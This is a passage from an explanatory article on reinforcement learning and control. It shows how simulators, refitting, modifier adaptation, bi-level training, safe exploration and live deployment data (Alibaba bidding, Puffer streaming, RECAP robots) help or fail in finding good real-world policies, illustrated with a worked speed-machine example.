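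A similar bound for short runs is highest at k = 0, which means not using the simulator at all. The bound is this pessimistic because it assumes that the simulator's accuracy collapses as soon as the policy changes. To test this assumption, Janner and colleagues trained a simulator on one policy's data, kept changing the policy, and measured the simulator's error on each version. The error grew with the distance from the original policy, but more slowly when the simulator was trained on more data. If the measured growth rate replaces the worst-case assumption, short simulated runs give a higher bound than none, provided the simulator's error is low enough.

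The tests used standard simulated robots, with the physics simulator MuJoCo standing in for the real world. On a four-legged "ant", MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method that used no simulator did after 3 million. MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on a one-legged hopper and 40 minutes on a two-legged walker. The rival method still did worse when it was given as many updates per real step, so the simulated data did contribute.

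Simulated runs of a single step retained much of the benefit on the hopper. Lengthening the runs from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. Runs of 200 steps did worse, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation by comparing a trained hopper policy's returns in the learned simulator and in MuJoCo, and found them highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the learned simulators tended to underestimate real returns, which is safer than overestimating them. Checking finished policies cannot rule out value inversions among other policies. Still, the result contrasts with the ant experiment in the last section, where MBPO had only a fixed set of recordings and failed at a new task.

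### How refitting can stall

A loop that refits its simulator can settle on a poor policy even when the simulator predicts that policy's return exactly. The speed machine from the earlier sections shows how. Its real return is 10u − u². Suppose its engineers trust their wear coefficient of 0.4 and blame every wrong prediction on the value of output, θ, which they had put at 10 per unit of speed. Their simulator is then

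Ĵ(u) = θu − 0.4u².

After each run they set θ to 10 − 0.6u, the value that reproduces the observed return, and move to the speed that now looks best, 1.25θ.

| Run | θ | Speed u | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −31.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 41.3 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 31.2 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 13.8 | 24.2 |
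| Eventually | 5.7 | 7.14 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

In the fourth run the machine is almost at its best speed and earns 25.0. The simulator had predicted only 9.5, so the engineers raise θ, and the next speed is 8.8. The distance from 7.14 shrinks by a quarter with every run, so the speed eventually settles there. Real outcomes have corrected most of the original mistake, since the machine no longer loses money, but it earns 20.4 instead of the 25 it could earn at a speed of 5.

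Every further run at 7.14 earns the predicted 20.4, so the data now reveal no problem. They are self-confirming because the policy produces only observations on which the simulator is right. Fitting θ to all the runs instead of the latest one leads to the same speed, because runs near 7.14 come to dominate the data.

The simulator predicts the return at 7.14 correctly but gets the slope wrong. The search stops there because the simulated slope is zero, but the real slope is −4.3, so a slightly lower speed would give a higher return. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes the same failure in industrial plants. Alternating between refitting the model and optimising can end at a point where the measured slopes are not zero.

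According to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), such a scheme reaches the real optimum only if the model and the plant have the same optimum for at least one setting of the model's parameters, a condition called "model adequacy". In the example, θ = 4 is such a setting, because the simulator's best speed is then 5. But the engineers would never settle on θ = 4. At a speed of 5 the simulator would predict a return of 10, the actual return would be 25, and they would change θ to 7. The setting therefore also has to be one that the refitting procedure would select.

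### Experimenting on purpose

If the engineers also doubt the wear coefficient, c, they can fit it along with θ. But at a speed of 7.14, every pair (θ, c) with θ − 7.14c = 2.86 fits the data perfectly, including the wrong pair (5.7, 0.4) and the right pair (10, 1). With noisy data, the estimates can move along this line without predicting any worse, which is a form of the parameter drift covered in "How a controller that learns from outcomes can still drift". One remedy is to run the machine at a speed other than the one that looks best.

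One run at a different speed is enough to determine θ and c. At a speed of 8 the machine earns 16, which adds the condition θ − 8c = 2. Only θ = 10 and c = 1 satisfy both conditions, so the best speed is 5. The machine earns 4.4 less in that run than at its original speed, and 4.6 more in every later run at speed 5.

In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory of this trade-off called dual control. A dual controller has to control the system as well as it can with its current knowledge while also investigating the system so that it can control it better later, and these aims partly conflict. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the consequences of each possible decision, can in principle find the best compromise. The calculation is often impractical, so engineers use approximations, such as adding a small probing signal to the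 controller's actions. In reinforcement learning, the same problem is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

Experiments help less if no setting of the simulator can reproduce reality. Suppose the engineers keep c at 0.4 and adjust only θ, but spend half of their runs at a speed of 5, which is the best speed. The θ with the smallest squared error over both halves then leads them to a speed of 7.47 for the other half, slightly worse than without the experiments. The experiments do reveal a discrepancy, because the simulator predicts 19.9 at a speed of 5 and the recorded outcome is 25, but no value of θ removes it. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee weakens in this case because even the best available simulator has a large error.

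### Correcting slopes instead of values

Process engineers, who choose settings such as temperatures and flow rates for industrial plants, have a method called modifier adaptation for simulators that refitting cannot make accurate. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces the method to work by Roberts in 1978 and credits its modern form to several papers, including a 2009 paper by Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin.

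The engineers leave the simulator as it is and add a correction to the quantity they optimise. After running the plant at setting u_k, they measure the slope of the real return there and compute

λ_k = J′(u_k) − Ĵ′(u_k),

the real slope minus the simulated one. They then choose the next setting by maximising Ĵ(u) + λ_k u. The corrected return has the same slope as the real one at u_k. If the process comes to rest, the corrected slope there is zero, so the real slope is zero too.

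For the speed machine with the original simulator, 10u − 0.4u², the correction is λ_k = −1.2u_k, and the next speed is

u_(k+1) = 12.5 − 1.5u_k.

This process has a fixed point at 5, the best speed, whatever the value of θ, because the correction cancels θ. But it never reaches 5 unless it starts there. From a speed of 6, it goes to 3.5, 7.25, 1.6 and 10.1, each time moving to the other side of 5 and ending up 1.5 times as far from it.

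The steps are too large because the simulator understates how sharply the return bends. The real slope falls by 2 for each unit of speed and the simulated slope by only 0.8, so closing a given difference in slope seems to require a change of speed 2.5 times too large. If the engineers move only a fifth of the way to the suggested speed each time, the update becomes

u_(k+1) = 2.5 + 0.5u_k,

which halves the distance from 5 with every step. From 12.5 the speed goes to 8.75, 6.9, 5.9 and 5.5, and the return rises from −31.3 to 10.9, 21.5, 24.1 and 24.8.

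Any fraction below 80% would work in this example, and 40% would reach 5 in one step. Choosing a good fraction requires a rough idea of how sharply the real return curves. With a wear coefficient of 1.5 instead of 0.4, the method would converge without damping, so overstating the wear is again safer than understating it.

Plants also have limits, for example on pressure, and a setting that respects them in the simulator may violate them in reality. Modifier adaptation therefore corrects the value and slope of the simulated limits in the same way. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* attributes to Marchetti and colleagues the general result that, with suitable corrections, a resting point of the corrected problem meets the first-order conditions for an optimum of the real plant. At such a point, no small permitted change brings a gain in proportion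 to its size, but there may be a better point elsewhere.

The method has to measure slopes, which is harder than measuring returns. The simplest way is to run the machine at two speeds, u and u + s, and divide the difference in return by s. Suppose the return of a single run has a standard deviation of 1. With s = 0.5, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 2.8, much larger than the real slope near the optimum. With s = 2, the standard deviation falls to 0.7, but the estimate is then an average slope over a wide interval, and the process settles with runs at speeds of 4 and 6 instead of 5. A plant with five settings needs at least six runs to estimate its slopes once. A neural network with a million parameters would need a million and one, so researchers train such policies by estimating slopes statistically from randomly varied actions.

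*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) points out that modifier adaptation does not learn a better model of the plant. The speed machine's simulator still predicts 40 at a speed of 5, and the correction at that speed does not apply at others. The engineers have found a good setting but still know little about the rest of the range.

### Tuning the simulator for its policy

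Reinforcement learning researchers call a related problem objective mismatch. Engineers usually fit a simulator to predict well, but they want it to produce a good policy, and the two goals can require different settings. In Singh's audit, for example, simulators with better short-range predictions often stopped producing policies that could walk. *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) argues that a simulator's accuracy is itself only a proxy for the real performance of its policies.

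Their remedy, which they develop further in a second paper, is bi-level reinforcement learning. An inner level trains a policy in the simulator as usual. An outer level runs that policy in the real system and changes the simulator's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the policy's real return, so the simulator no longer has to reproduce what happened there.

On the speed machine, a simulator with parameter θ produces the speed u = 1.25θ. The effect of θ on the real return is therefore

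dJ/dθ = J′(u) · du/dθ = (10 − 2u) · 1.25.

The first factor comes from real runs and the second from the simulator alone. The outer level stops changing θ when the real slope is zero, at θ = 4 and a speed of 5. The simulator then predicts a return of 10, but the real return is 25. Training in the simulator therefore produces the best policy even though the simulator predicts its return poorly.

For a neural network there is no simple formula that gives the policy as a function of θ. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, use the fact that training ends where the simulated slope g is zero. If θ changes slightly, g changes too, and the policy has to move until g is zero again. This gives

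du/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ) / (∂g/∂u).

In the example, g = θ − 0.8u, so the result is 1/0.8 = 1.25, as before. For a policy with many parameters, ∂g/∂u is a very large matrix, and the division is replaced by solving a system of linear equations. The inner level does not have to finish training before each change to θ, as long as the policy changes much faster than the simulator.

Anand and colleagues tested the method on three small problems, all with a simulated "reality". One had three states and two actions, another was a linear system with random disturbances, and in the third a quadcopter had to hover at a chosen point. The "real" and simulated quadcopters used the same program, but the simulated one began with half the correct mass. A policy trained only in the simulator made the "real" quadcopter hover in the wrong place, and bi-level training removed most of this error. The resulting policy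 was close to optimal even though the estimated mass settled at a wrong value, as θ did in the speed example.

Training the policy directly on the "real" quadcopter also reduced the gap, so the test does not show an advantage over the simpler approach. The quadcopter's training curves extend to about 300,000 outer iterations, and the algorithm collects new data from the real system in each one. Anand and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations and say that larger problems need further algorithms. They expect a practical benefit from adjusting the simulator because it often has only a few meaningful parameters, such as masses and friction values, which can be easier and more stable to adjust than a large policy network.

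A simulator tuned for one policy may recommend poor actions on another task. Suppose the price of the speed machine's output rises, so that the real return is 12u − u². The tuned simulator becomes 6u − 0.4u² and recommends a speed of 7.5, which earns 33.75. Staying at 5 would earn 35, and the best speed, 6, would earn 36. Many parameter settings usually produce the same best policy, so Anand and colleagues suggest, as a partial safeguard, choosing the one among them that predicts best. If the engineers can adjust the wear coefficient c as well as θ, every pair in which θ is ten times c leads to a speed of 5 at the original price, but only θ = 10 with c = 1 also predicts the returns correctly.

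### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

Tuning a simulator for one policy leaves it free to be wrong about all the others. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, aim for a simulator that is right about the return of every policy that a search might select. They look for the simulator that minimises

max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|,

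the largest error in the return of any policy. They treat this as a game in which one player chooses a policy to expose the simulator's errors and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce them.

A simulator that minimises error in returns can ignore anything that does not affect any policy's reward, such as static on a television in the room where a robot works. One that minimises average prediction error may devote much of its capacity to predicting the static.

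Searching over all policies for the largest error in return is expensive, so Dann and colleagues replace it with a task that standard reinforcement learning can handle. They reward a policy, at each step in the real system, for the distance between what the simulator predicted and what happened. They prove that, if small differences in state make only small differences in value, the largest error in any policy's return is at most a constant times the highest total that such a policy can collect. The training procedure repeats four steps:

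1. Train a neural network, the critic, to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.
2. Adjust the simulator so that the critic can no longer do so.
3. Train a policy to reach states where the critic still finds large differences.
4. Run this policy in the real system and add the results to the data.

Dual control experiments add some investigation to a controller's normal work, whereas here a separate policy only investigates. But the substitute task gives up part of the original aim. The bound holds in only one direction, so a policy can collect a large reward for prediction errors that hardly affect any return. For example, it could be rewarded for watching a television whose picture is badly predicted. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the method is more conservative and less data-efficient than the original objective because the critic focuses on single steps.

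They tested the simulators' accuracy on five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples from "sensitive" regions, where the motion changes abruptly, for instance when a foot touches the ground or a joint reaches its limit. The numbers are prediction errors, so lower is better:

| Task | Standard fit, all regions | Policy-aware, all regions | Standard fit, sensitive regions | Policy-aware, sensitive regions |
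|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

In the sensitive regions, the standard simulator had 1.55 to 2.20 times the error of the policy-aware simulator. On the pendulum, the policy-aware simulator became less accurate on average but more accurate where the motion is hardest to predict. The comparison is tilted towards the policy-aware simulator, because it received new data from the places where it was wrong, while the standard simulator learned only from the initial data. The table therefore does not show how much of the improvement is due to the new objective.

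In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in the "real" environment, again a physics simulator. The standard method collected its data with a policy that pursued the task's normal reward. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator. The policies trained in the policy-aware simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard simulators did not reach meaningful performance on three.

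This result supports Ross and Bagnell's case for exploration, since data from reward-seeking runs were not enough to build a reliable simulator. But the two methods also fitted their simulators differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration. It also provides little evidence about physical machines. A robot that acts fifty times a second would need five and a half hours for a million steps, and during that time the policy would be steering it towards the situations that the simulator predicts least accurately, which for a walking robot may well be falls.

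### Half an hour on a real robot

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues tested their method, SimDist, on physical robots with 15 to 30 minutes of real data per task. They kept the amount small by correcting only one part of a simulator and relying on simulated training for the rest.

In SimDist's learned world model, an encoder compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a short list of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts how these numbers will change under a sequence of actions. A reward model scores each predicted step, and a value model estimates the total reward after the last one. As it acts, the robot plans by generating many possible action sequences, predicting and scoring their results, and giving the better ones more weight in choosing its next action.

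The team first trained all the parts on data from a conventional physics simulator, using 100,000 runs for a robot arm and 100 million for a four-legged robot, and deliberately included mistakes, recoveries and failed attempts. They then ran the real robot and refitted only the dynamics model to the recordings, repeating this several times. They reasoned that a simulator is most likely to be wrong about what an action does, such as whether a foot slips. The reward and value models only have to rank situations correctly, and a peg close to its hole is better than one far away both in simulation and in reality.

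The arm had to insert a peg into a hole and screw a leg onto a table. The four-legged robot had to cross slippery Teflon-covered slopes and soft foam. SimDist improved steadily on all four tasks, and Levy and colleagues report that it typically scored about twice as high as any method they compared it with. Several of those methods retrained the policy directly on real data, and their performance often collapsed during training. On the arm tasks, these methods also used 20 human demonstrations, which SimDist in its basic form did not.

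Before the team refitted the dynamics model to real data, the model predicted that a foot would stay in place on the Teflon. Afterwards it predicted that the foot would slip, and the planner chose different movements. On a real run that the team had kept out of training, the prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

When the team also updated the encoder, performance collapsed completely, because the encoder's outputs no longer meant what they had when the frozen reward and value models were trained. Updating the value model also destroyed what it had learned.

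The variety of the simulated data mattered just as much. In further tests, which used a simulator in place of the real world, the controller inserted the peg in 90% of attempts after the full simulated training. It succeeded in 10% when the training used an equal amount of data from expert runs alone, and in 6% when it used a tenth of the full data.

SimDist is the only one of the newer methods here with results from physical robots. Those results cover only four tasks, with 20 runs for each success rate on the arm and 15 for each result on the four-legged robot. The team collected real data only from the planner's attempts at the tasks, so a SimDist robot could in principle settle into self-confirming behaviour like the speed machine at 7.14.

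In this method, real outcomes correct only the short-term predictions. The planner predicts one second ahead for the arm and half a second for the four-legged robot. Beyond that, it relies on the value model, which comes from the physics simulator and is not updated from real runs. Levy and colleagues note that this can limit performance once the value model no longer distinguishes good real runs from better ones, and suggest that further progress may require updating it from real data too.

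## Learning from deployment itself

Real outcomes can also change the policy directly, without a simulator. The engineers of the speed machine, for example, could run it at a speed of 8, where it earns 16, and then at 7, where it earns 21. They would then try 6 and 5, and stop when a run at 4 earned 24, less than the 25 earned at 5. This search finds the best speed in five real runs, and the wrong wear coefficient doesn't affect it because the engineers never use it.

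Learning from deployment requires a real run to test each candidate controller, which is why designers turned to simulators. Most systems that learn this way therefore stay close to a policy that already works, and some still use a simulator for part of the job.

### A simulator that ranked policies badly

Large shopping websites hold an auction for each chance to show somebody an advertisement. There are too many auctions for advertisers to bid by hand, so a program bids for them. It tracks the remaining budget and time, sets a bidding price, and tries to win as much value as possible before the budget runs out. Developers had trained such programs only in a simulator built from past auctions, because they considered live training unsafe.

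Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, identify two main differences between this simulator and the real advertising system at Alibaba, which owns the shopping website Taobao. The real system first uses a rough valuation to reduce about a million advertisers to about a hundred, then chooses the winner through a more accurate valuation and an auction. The simulator has only the second stage because computing power is limited. It also uses fixed market prices, much as the wind farm simulator replayed recorded wind speeds, whereas real prices depend on all the advertisers' bids and can change while a policy is in training.

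Mou and colleagues scored ten policies in the simulator and then tested them on the live system:

| Policy, by simulated rank | Score in the simulator | Result of the live test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9118 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 0.8731 | +3.1% |
| 3 | 0.8656 | −3.2% |
| 4 | 0.8656 | +1.2% |
| 5 | 0.8594 | +4.3% |
| 6 | 0.8563 | +4.3% |
| 7 | 0.8535 | +4.4% |
| 8 | 0.8434 | −1.5% |
| 9 | 0.8428 | +3.6% |
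| 10 | 0.8111 | +3.8% |

The policy with the best simulated score lost 2.5% in the live test, and the one ranked seventh gained the most. The simulator put 30 of the 45 pairs of policies in the wrong order, and the rank correlation was about −0.5. With only ten policies, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six. The table is therefore good evidence that the simulator predicted the live results poorly, but weak evidence that its ranking was worse than a random one. Eight of the ten simulated scores also lie between 0.84 and 0.88, so the simulator might still have given a really bad policy a clearly lower score.

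### Exploring within a safety zone

Mou and colleagues argue that improving the simulator would achieve little, because the real system is complex and keeps changing. They designed a procedure that learns from live auctions instead:

1. Start with the policy already in use, μ_s, which has acceptable results.
2. For a limited number of steps, bid somewhat more or less than μ_s would, and record what happens.
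3. Train a new policy on the records, with a method that is pessimistic about bids that rarely occur in them.
4. Use the new policy's estimates to decide which bids to favour in the next round of exploration, and repeat from step 2.

The size of the permitted deviation, ξ, comes from a limit on how much a change in one bid can matter. Let Q be the total value that follows from a given bid in a given situation. Under assumptions about how quickly wins increase with the bid, Mou and colleagues derive a constant L_Q such that changing the bid by one unit changes Q by at most L_Q. A deviation of ξ in one step then costs at most L_Q · ξ. If exploration begins at step t₁ and lasts ΔT steps, the total loss is at most ξ · γ^(t₁) · L_Q · ΔT, where γ is the discount factor. To keep this below a tolerated loss of ε_s, the deviation has to satisfy

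ξ ≤ ε_s / (L_Q · γ^(t₁) · ΔT).

Suppose μ_s wins a total value of 1,000 and the designers tolerate a loss of 5%, so ε_s is 50. If L_Q is 20, bids may deviate by up to 0.5 when exploration lasts for the first five steps, or up to 0.25 when it lasts for ten.

The guarantee depends on L_Q, which depends on limits on prices, values and the number of auctions won. If these limits are too low, the zone is too wide. The value won jumps whenever a slightly higher bid wins one more auction, so the formula is approximate and works best with many small auctions.

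This notion of safety suits bidding better than the one common in safe-exploration research. Many methods in that field assume a set of safe actions for each state, and some require the designer to know the safe states in advance. In bidding, no single action is forbidden, and a poor bid does little harm if the total over the whole run stays high.

In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, exploration that favoured promising bids reduced the value won by 1.83% compared with μ_s, while exploration that only deviated at random reduced it by 3.32%. Both losses were within the 5% limit.

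Mou and colleagues collected data from 10,000 advertisers and tested four successive policies on 1,500. Compared with a policy trained in the simulator, the new policies obtained 3.20%, 3.41%, 3.57% and 3.75% more value. The first was trained only on records of μ_s, before any exploration, so most of the gain came from replacing simulated outcomes with real ones. Three rounds of exploration added only 0.55 percentage points.

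Even this addition is uncertain. When Mou and colleagues repeated the training with ten different random starting points, the live results ranged from −0.53% to +3.01%, a spread much wider than 0.55 points. In a second comparison, with μ_s itself, the four policies gained 3.21%, 0.65%, 0.47% and 0.95%, which is not a steady improvement. The advantage over training in the simulator is better established, since nine of the ten repetitions beat it and the average gain over all ten was 1.3%.

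The simulator still contributed, because μ_s had been trained in simulation. Live use had then shown that its results were acceptable, which its simulated score could not show.

The safety zone also stays centred on μ_s in every round, which limits what exploration can discover. If the speed machine's engineers may only try speeds within 0.5 of 8, they will find that 7.5 earns 18.75 and that slower seems better, but they will have no data on a speed of 5. Mou and colleagues' trained policies may bid outside the zone, but they then have to extrapolate. The engineers could instead move the zone each time a new speed proves better, and would reach 5 in six moves. However, the zone would then limit losses only relative to the latest speed, so after a series of misleading measurements they could end up at a speed that earns far less than 8 does.

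### A randomised trial in video streaming

A larger comparison comes from Puffer, a public website for watching television. A video service divides each programme into short chunks and compresses each chunk to several sizes. A controller decides which size to send next. Larger chunks give a better picture, but playback stalls if one arrives too late.

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) used the website to run a randomised trial of five controllers for about eight months in 2019. Viewers did not know which controller they had. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams totalling 13.1 years, with at least 2.5 years for each controller.

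| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video the player has in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead using an average of recent network speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
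| Fugu | Plans ahead using a neural network trained on Puffer's own records | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve had lower picture quality than the simple rule, and the difference in stalling was within the margin of error. Fugu had the best picture quality and stalled less than every controller except RobustMPC-HM, which had the worst picture quality.

Fugu learns from deployment only how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. Its neural network outputs a probability for each range of arrival times, and a conventional planning rule uses these probabilities to choose the next five chunks. Every chunk sent by any of the five controllers provides a training example, so Fugu needs no special experiments. The network is a small simulator of the viewer's connection, so Fugu closely resembles the methods that refit a simulator. But it plans only about ten seconds ahead and replans after every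 chunk, so its errors have little time to build up.

The comparison with Pensieve does not isolate the effect of training on real data. Pensieve optimises for a high data rate, while Fugu optimises for measured picture quality and receives information about the quality of every available version of the video. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Pensieve might do better with this information.

A preprint of the study, *Learning in situ* (2019), includes a fairer comparison. The researchers trained a second version of Fugu in an emulator, which imitates network connections in software. This version used the same planning rule and type of neural network as the original, so the main difference was the source of the data. The researchers called its behaviour on the live website "catastrophic".

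Using real recordings in a simulator did not solve the problem either. Yan and colleagues retrained one of the older algorithms on network speeds recorded at Puffer, and its live results hardly changed. One possible reason is that connection speed depends partly on file size, so a simulator is inaccurate if it replays a recorded speed when the controller sends a file of a different size. Alibaba's simulator made a similar error with market prices.

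During the trial, training Fugu on data from its deployment mattered more than retraining it continually. Yan and colleagues retrained it every day on the previous two weeks of records, but in August 2019, versions last trained between February and May did about as well. The researchers warn that an unfamiliar kind of user could still make Fugu fail before the next retraining.

### Traffic lights with two layers

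A controller can also use a simulator to generate policies and real outcomes to choose among them. Prothmann developed such a design for traffic lights in *Organic Traffic Control* (2011). Engineers usually prepare signal plans in advance for different times of day, but traffic does not always follow the expected pattern. For example, traffic on the Südtangente, a main road in Karlsruhe, dropped sharply one Sunday afternoon in June 2010 while Germany was playing England in the football World Cup.

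Prothmann wanted traffic lights that could find new plans for such situations by themselves. Testing untried plans on real traffic risks causing congestion, and training everything in advance leaves the lights unprepared for the unexpected. His design therefore adds two layers of learning to an ordinary signal controller. Sommer, in *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, describes how they work together:

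1. Detectors in the road measure the traffic in each direction.
2. The on-line layer searches its stored rules, which assign signal plans to traffic situations. If it has a rule for the current situation, it applies the plan.
3. If the situation is new, the on-line layer applies the best plan it has for the time being and passes the measurements to the off-line layer.
4. The off-line layer runs an evolutionary search. It generates many plans, tests them in a traffic simulator, and varies the better ones to produce the next generation.
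5. The on-line layer receives the resulting plans as new rules and applies them to the real lights.
6. It monitors how well each plan works and changes the plan's rating accordingly.

Suppose the simulator predicts an average delay of 30 seconds for plan A and 35 for plan B, but the real delays are 45 and 38. The on-line layer first tries A, measures 45 seconds and lowers A's rating. It then tries B, measures 38 seconds and keeps B. The real outcomes have corrected a value inversion after one bad trial.

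Suppose a plan C has a simulated delay of 50 seconds and a real delay of 32. The off-line layer discards it, so the on-line layer never measures it. The ratings can therefore correct the simulator's mistakes about plans it overrates, but not about plans it underrates. In this design, the measured outcomes also change only the ratings, not the simulator's model of traffic, so the search can make the same kind of mistake again in another unfamiliar situation.

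Overrated plans are more dangerous than underrated ones, so the on-line layer provides the more important correction. However, Prothmann tested the design on simulated intersections, using traffic data from real cities. Those tests can show that the two layers work together, but they provide little evidence of how well the on-line layer corrects errors in how a simulator models real traffic.

### Robots that practise on real tasks

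Robots can now learn complicated household and factory tasks from their own attempts. The company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, a method for training neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used RECAP to train two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

The robots' initial policy comes from imitating people rather than from a simulator. The network trains on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then on demonstrations of the particular task. After that, the robot attempts the task repeatedly. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.

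The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large additional penalty if the attempt fails, so the robot earns most by succeeding quickly. A second neural network, the value function, learns from these results to predict the remaining reward from the camera images. If an attempt is going to succeed, this is simply minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a series of N actions is

A = (reward during the N steps) + (predicted reward afterwards) − (predicted reward before).

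Suppose the value function predicts that 200 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped something and the second prediction were 180, the advantage would be −30.

RECAP uses these values to label the robot's actions as positive or negative, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is at work, RECAP always sets the label to positive, so the policy favours the kind of action that earlier led to better results than expected.

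On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, learning from real attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. In another experiment, robots learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, they succeeded 97% of the time.

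Real feedback did not improve every measure in every round. For box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose well above their original level after the second. Each of these rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Training restarts from the original pre-trained network each round, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds.

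RECAP learns from real outcomes, but it needs people to label the results, reset the equipment and sometimes correct the robot. Its exploration is also simple, relying on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

### When a model judges the outcome

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, removed most of this human work by letting a neural network judge the robot's progress. The network first learns from demonstrations to imitate people and to predict how many steps remain until the goal. The researchers then make two copies. One becomes the policy and continues to learn. The other stays fixed and provides the reward,

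r = d(before) − d(after),

where d is its prediction of the number of steps left. If the prediction falls from 40 to 37 after an action, the reward is 3. The fixed copy also decides when the robot has succeeded, which it does when d is close to zero.

The feedback in this method is partly real and partly predicted. The robot moves real objects and the camera records what happens, so the policy cannot exploit errors in simulated physics. But a model predicts the reward, and real successes and failures never correct that model, so the reward remains a fixed proxy.

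In a simplified calculation without discounting, the rewards over an attempt add up to the first prediction minus the last. If the model predicts 40 steps at the start and 2 at the end, the robot receives a total reward of 38, even if the object only appears to be in place. Ghasemipour and colleagues discount future rewards heavily, so their totals differ, but those totals still come entirely from the model's predictions.

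The method nevertheless worked well on real robots. In one task, an arm had to push coloured blocks to places named in an instruction. The success rate rose from about 63% to about 87% after about 20 hours of practice on three or four robots. The practice added only about 3% to the number of recorded attempts at the task. One person supervised all the robots, mainly to reset them when a block fell off the table or the blocks had not moved for some time.

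The researchers then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which did not appear in the robot demonstrations and tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. Two robots practised for about eight hours, and their success rate rose from about 63% to 85%. They learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. The reward model had not been trained on this task either, but it had been trained on a large collection of images and text from the web. In simulated tests, reward models without this web training were much less useful.

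The researchers observed two limits of such a model. In a simulated task, the robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers had to add a reward for true success, which the simulator could detect. They also report that training past the point of best performance can reduce the success rate, and that the method needs a better rule for when to stop. Goodhart's law predicts this rise and fall for a proxy, and here it occurred in a system that continues to collect new observations.

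Neither robot project compared its method with training in a simulator. Their results show that practice on a real task can improve a policy, but not that it is the only way to do so. SCORE (see "Limiting the damage without real outcomes") also improved policies for real robots, but without practice on the real task.

### The price of real trials

Exploration loses some value even within a safe range. At Alibaba the loss was 1.83% of the value won. If a tenth of all advertisers took part for a month, the total loss would be about 0.18% of a month's value. If the additional gain of 0.55% was real and applied to everyone afterwards, the platform would recover that loss in about ten days. The trade-off looks favourable because the same policy can serve many advertisers, but the advertisers who took part in the exploration bear the whole loss.

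Learning from rare failures takes a lot of data, because most trials provide no information about them. Only 4% of the streams in the Puffer trial stalled. Yan and colleagues estimate that even with a year of viewing for each controller, they could not reliably distinguish a 20% reduction in stalling from chance. Earlier studies had claimed improvements of 10–15% based on live experiments lasting hours or days, or on tests with recorded network speeds.

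The problem is worse for physical robots. If a new policy reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an experiment needs about 4,700 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At ten minutes per attempt, which is typical of RECAP's tasks, that is almost 800 hours of robot time per policy. Even 3,000 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. These results no longer apply directly once the policy changes.

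Learning also becomes slow when outcomes arrive late. Fugu gets feedback within seconds, and RECAP's robots finish an attempt in 5 to 15 minutes. If a machine's bearings take a year to wear out, ten rounds of learning take ten years. Running many machines at once provides more data per round but does not shorten the wait. Yan and colleagues restricted learning to predictions that the system could check soon afterwards. A designer who cannot do this may have to use an early sign of wear instead, which is another proxy (see "How a controller that learns from outcomes can still drift").

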